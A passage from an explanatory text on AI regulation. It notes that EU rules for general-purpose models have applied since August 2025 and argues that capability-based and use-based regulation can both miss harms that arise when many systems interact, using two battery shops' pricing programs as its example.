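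The EU also has rules that cover general-purpose models whatever a customer does with them. These rules have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Even a government that regulated AI by both ability and use could miss harm that many systems cause together. For example, the two battery shops' pricing programs have no dangerous ability, and setting the price of a battery is not a high-risk use.
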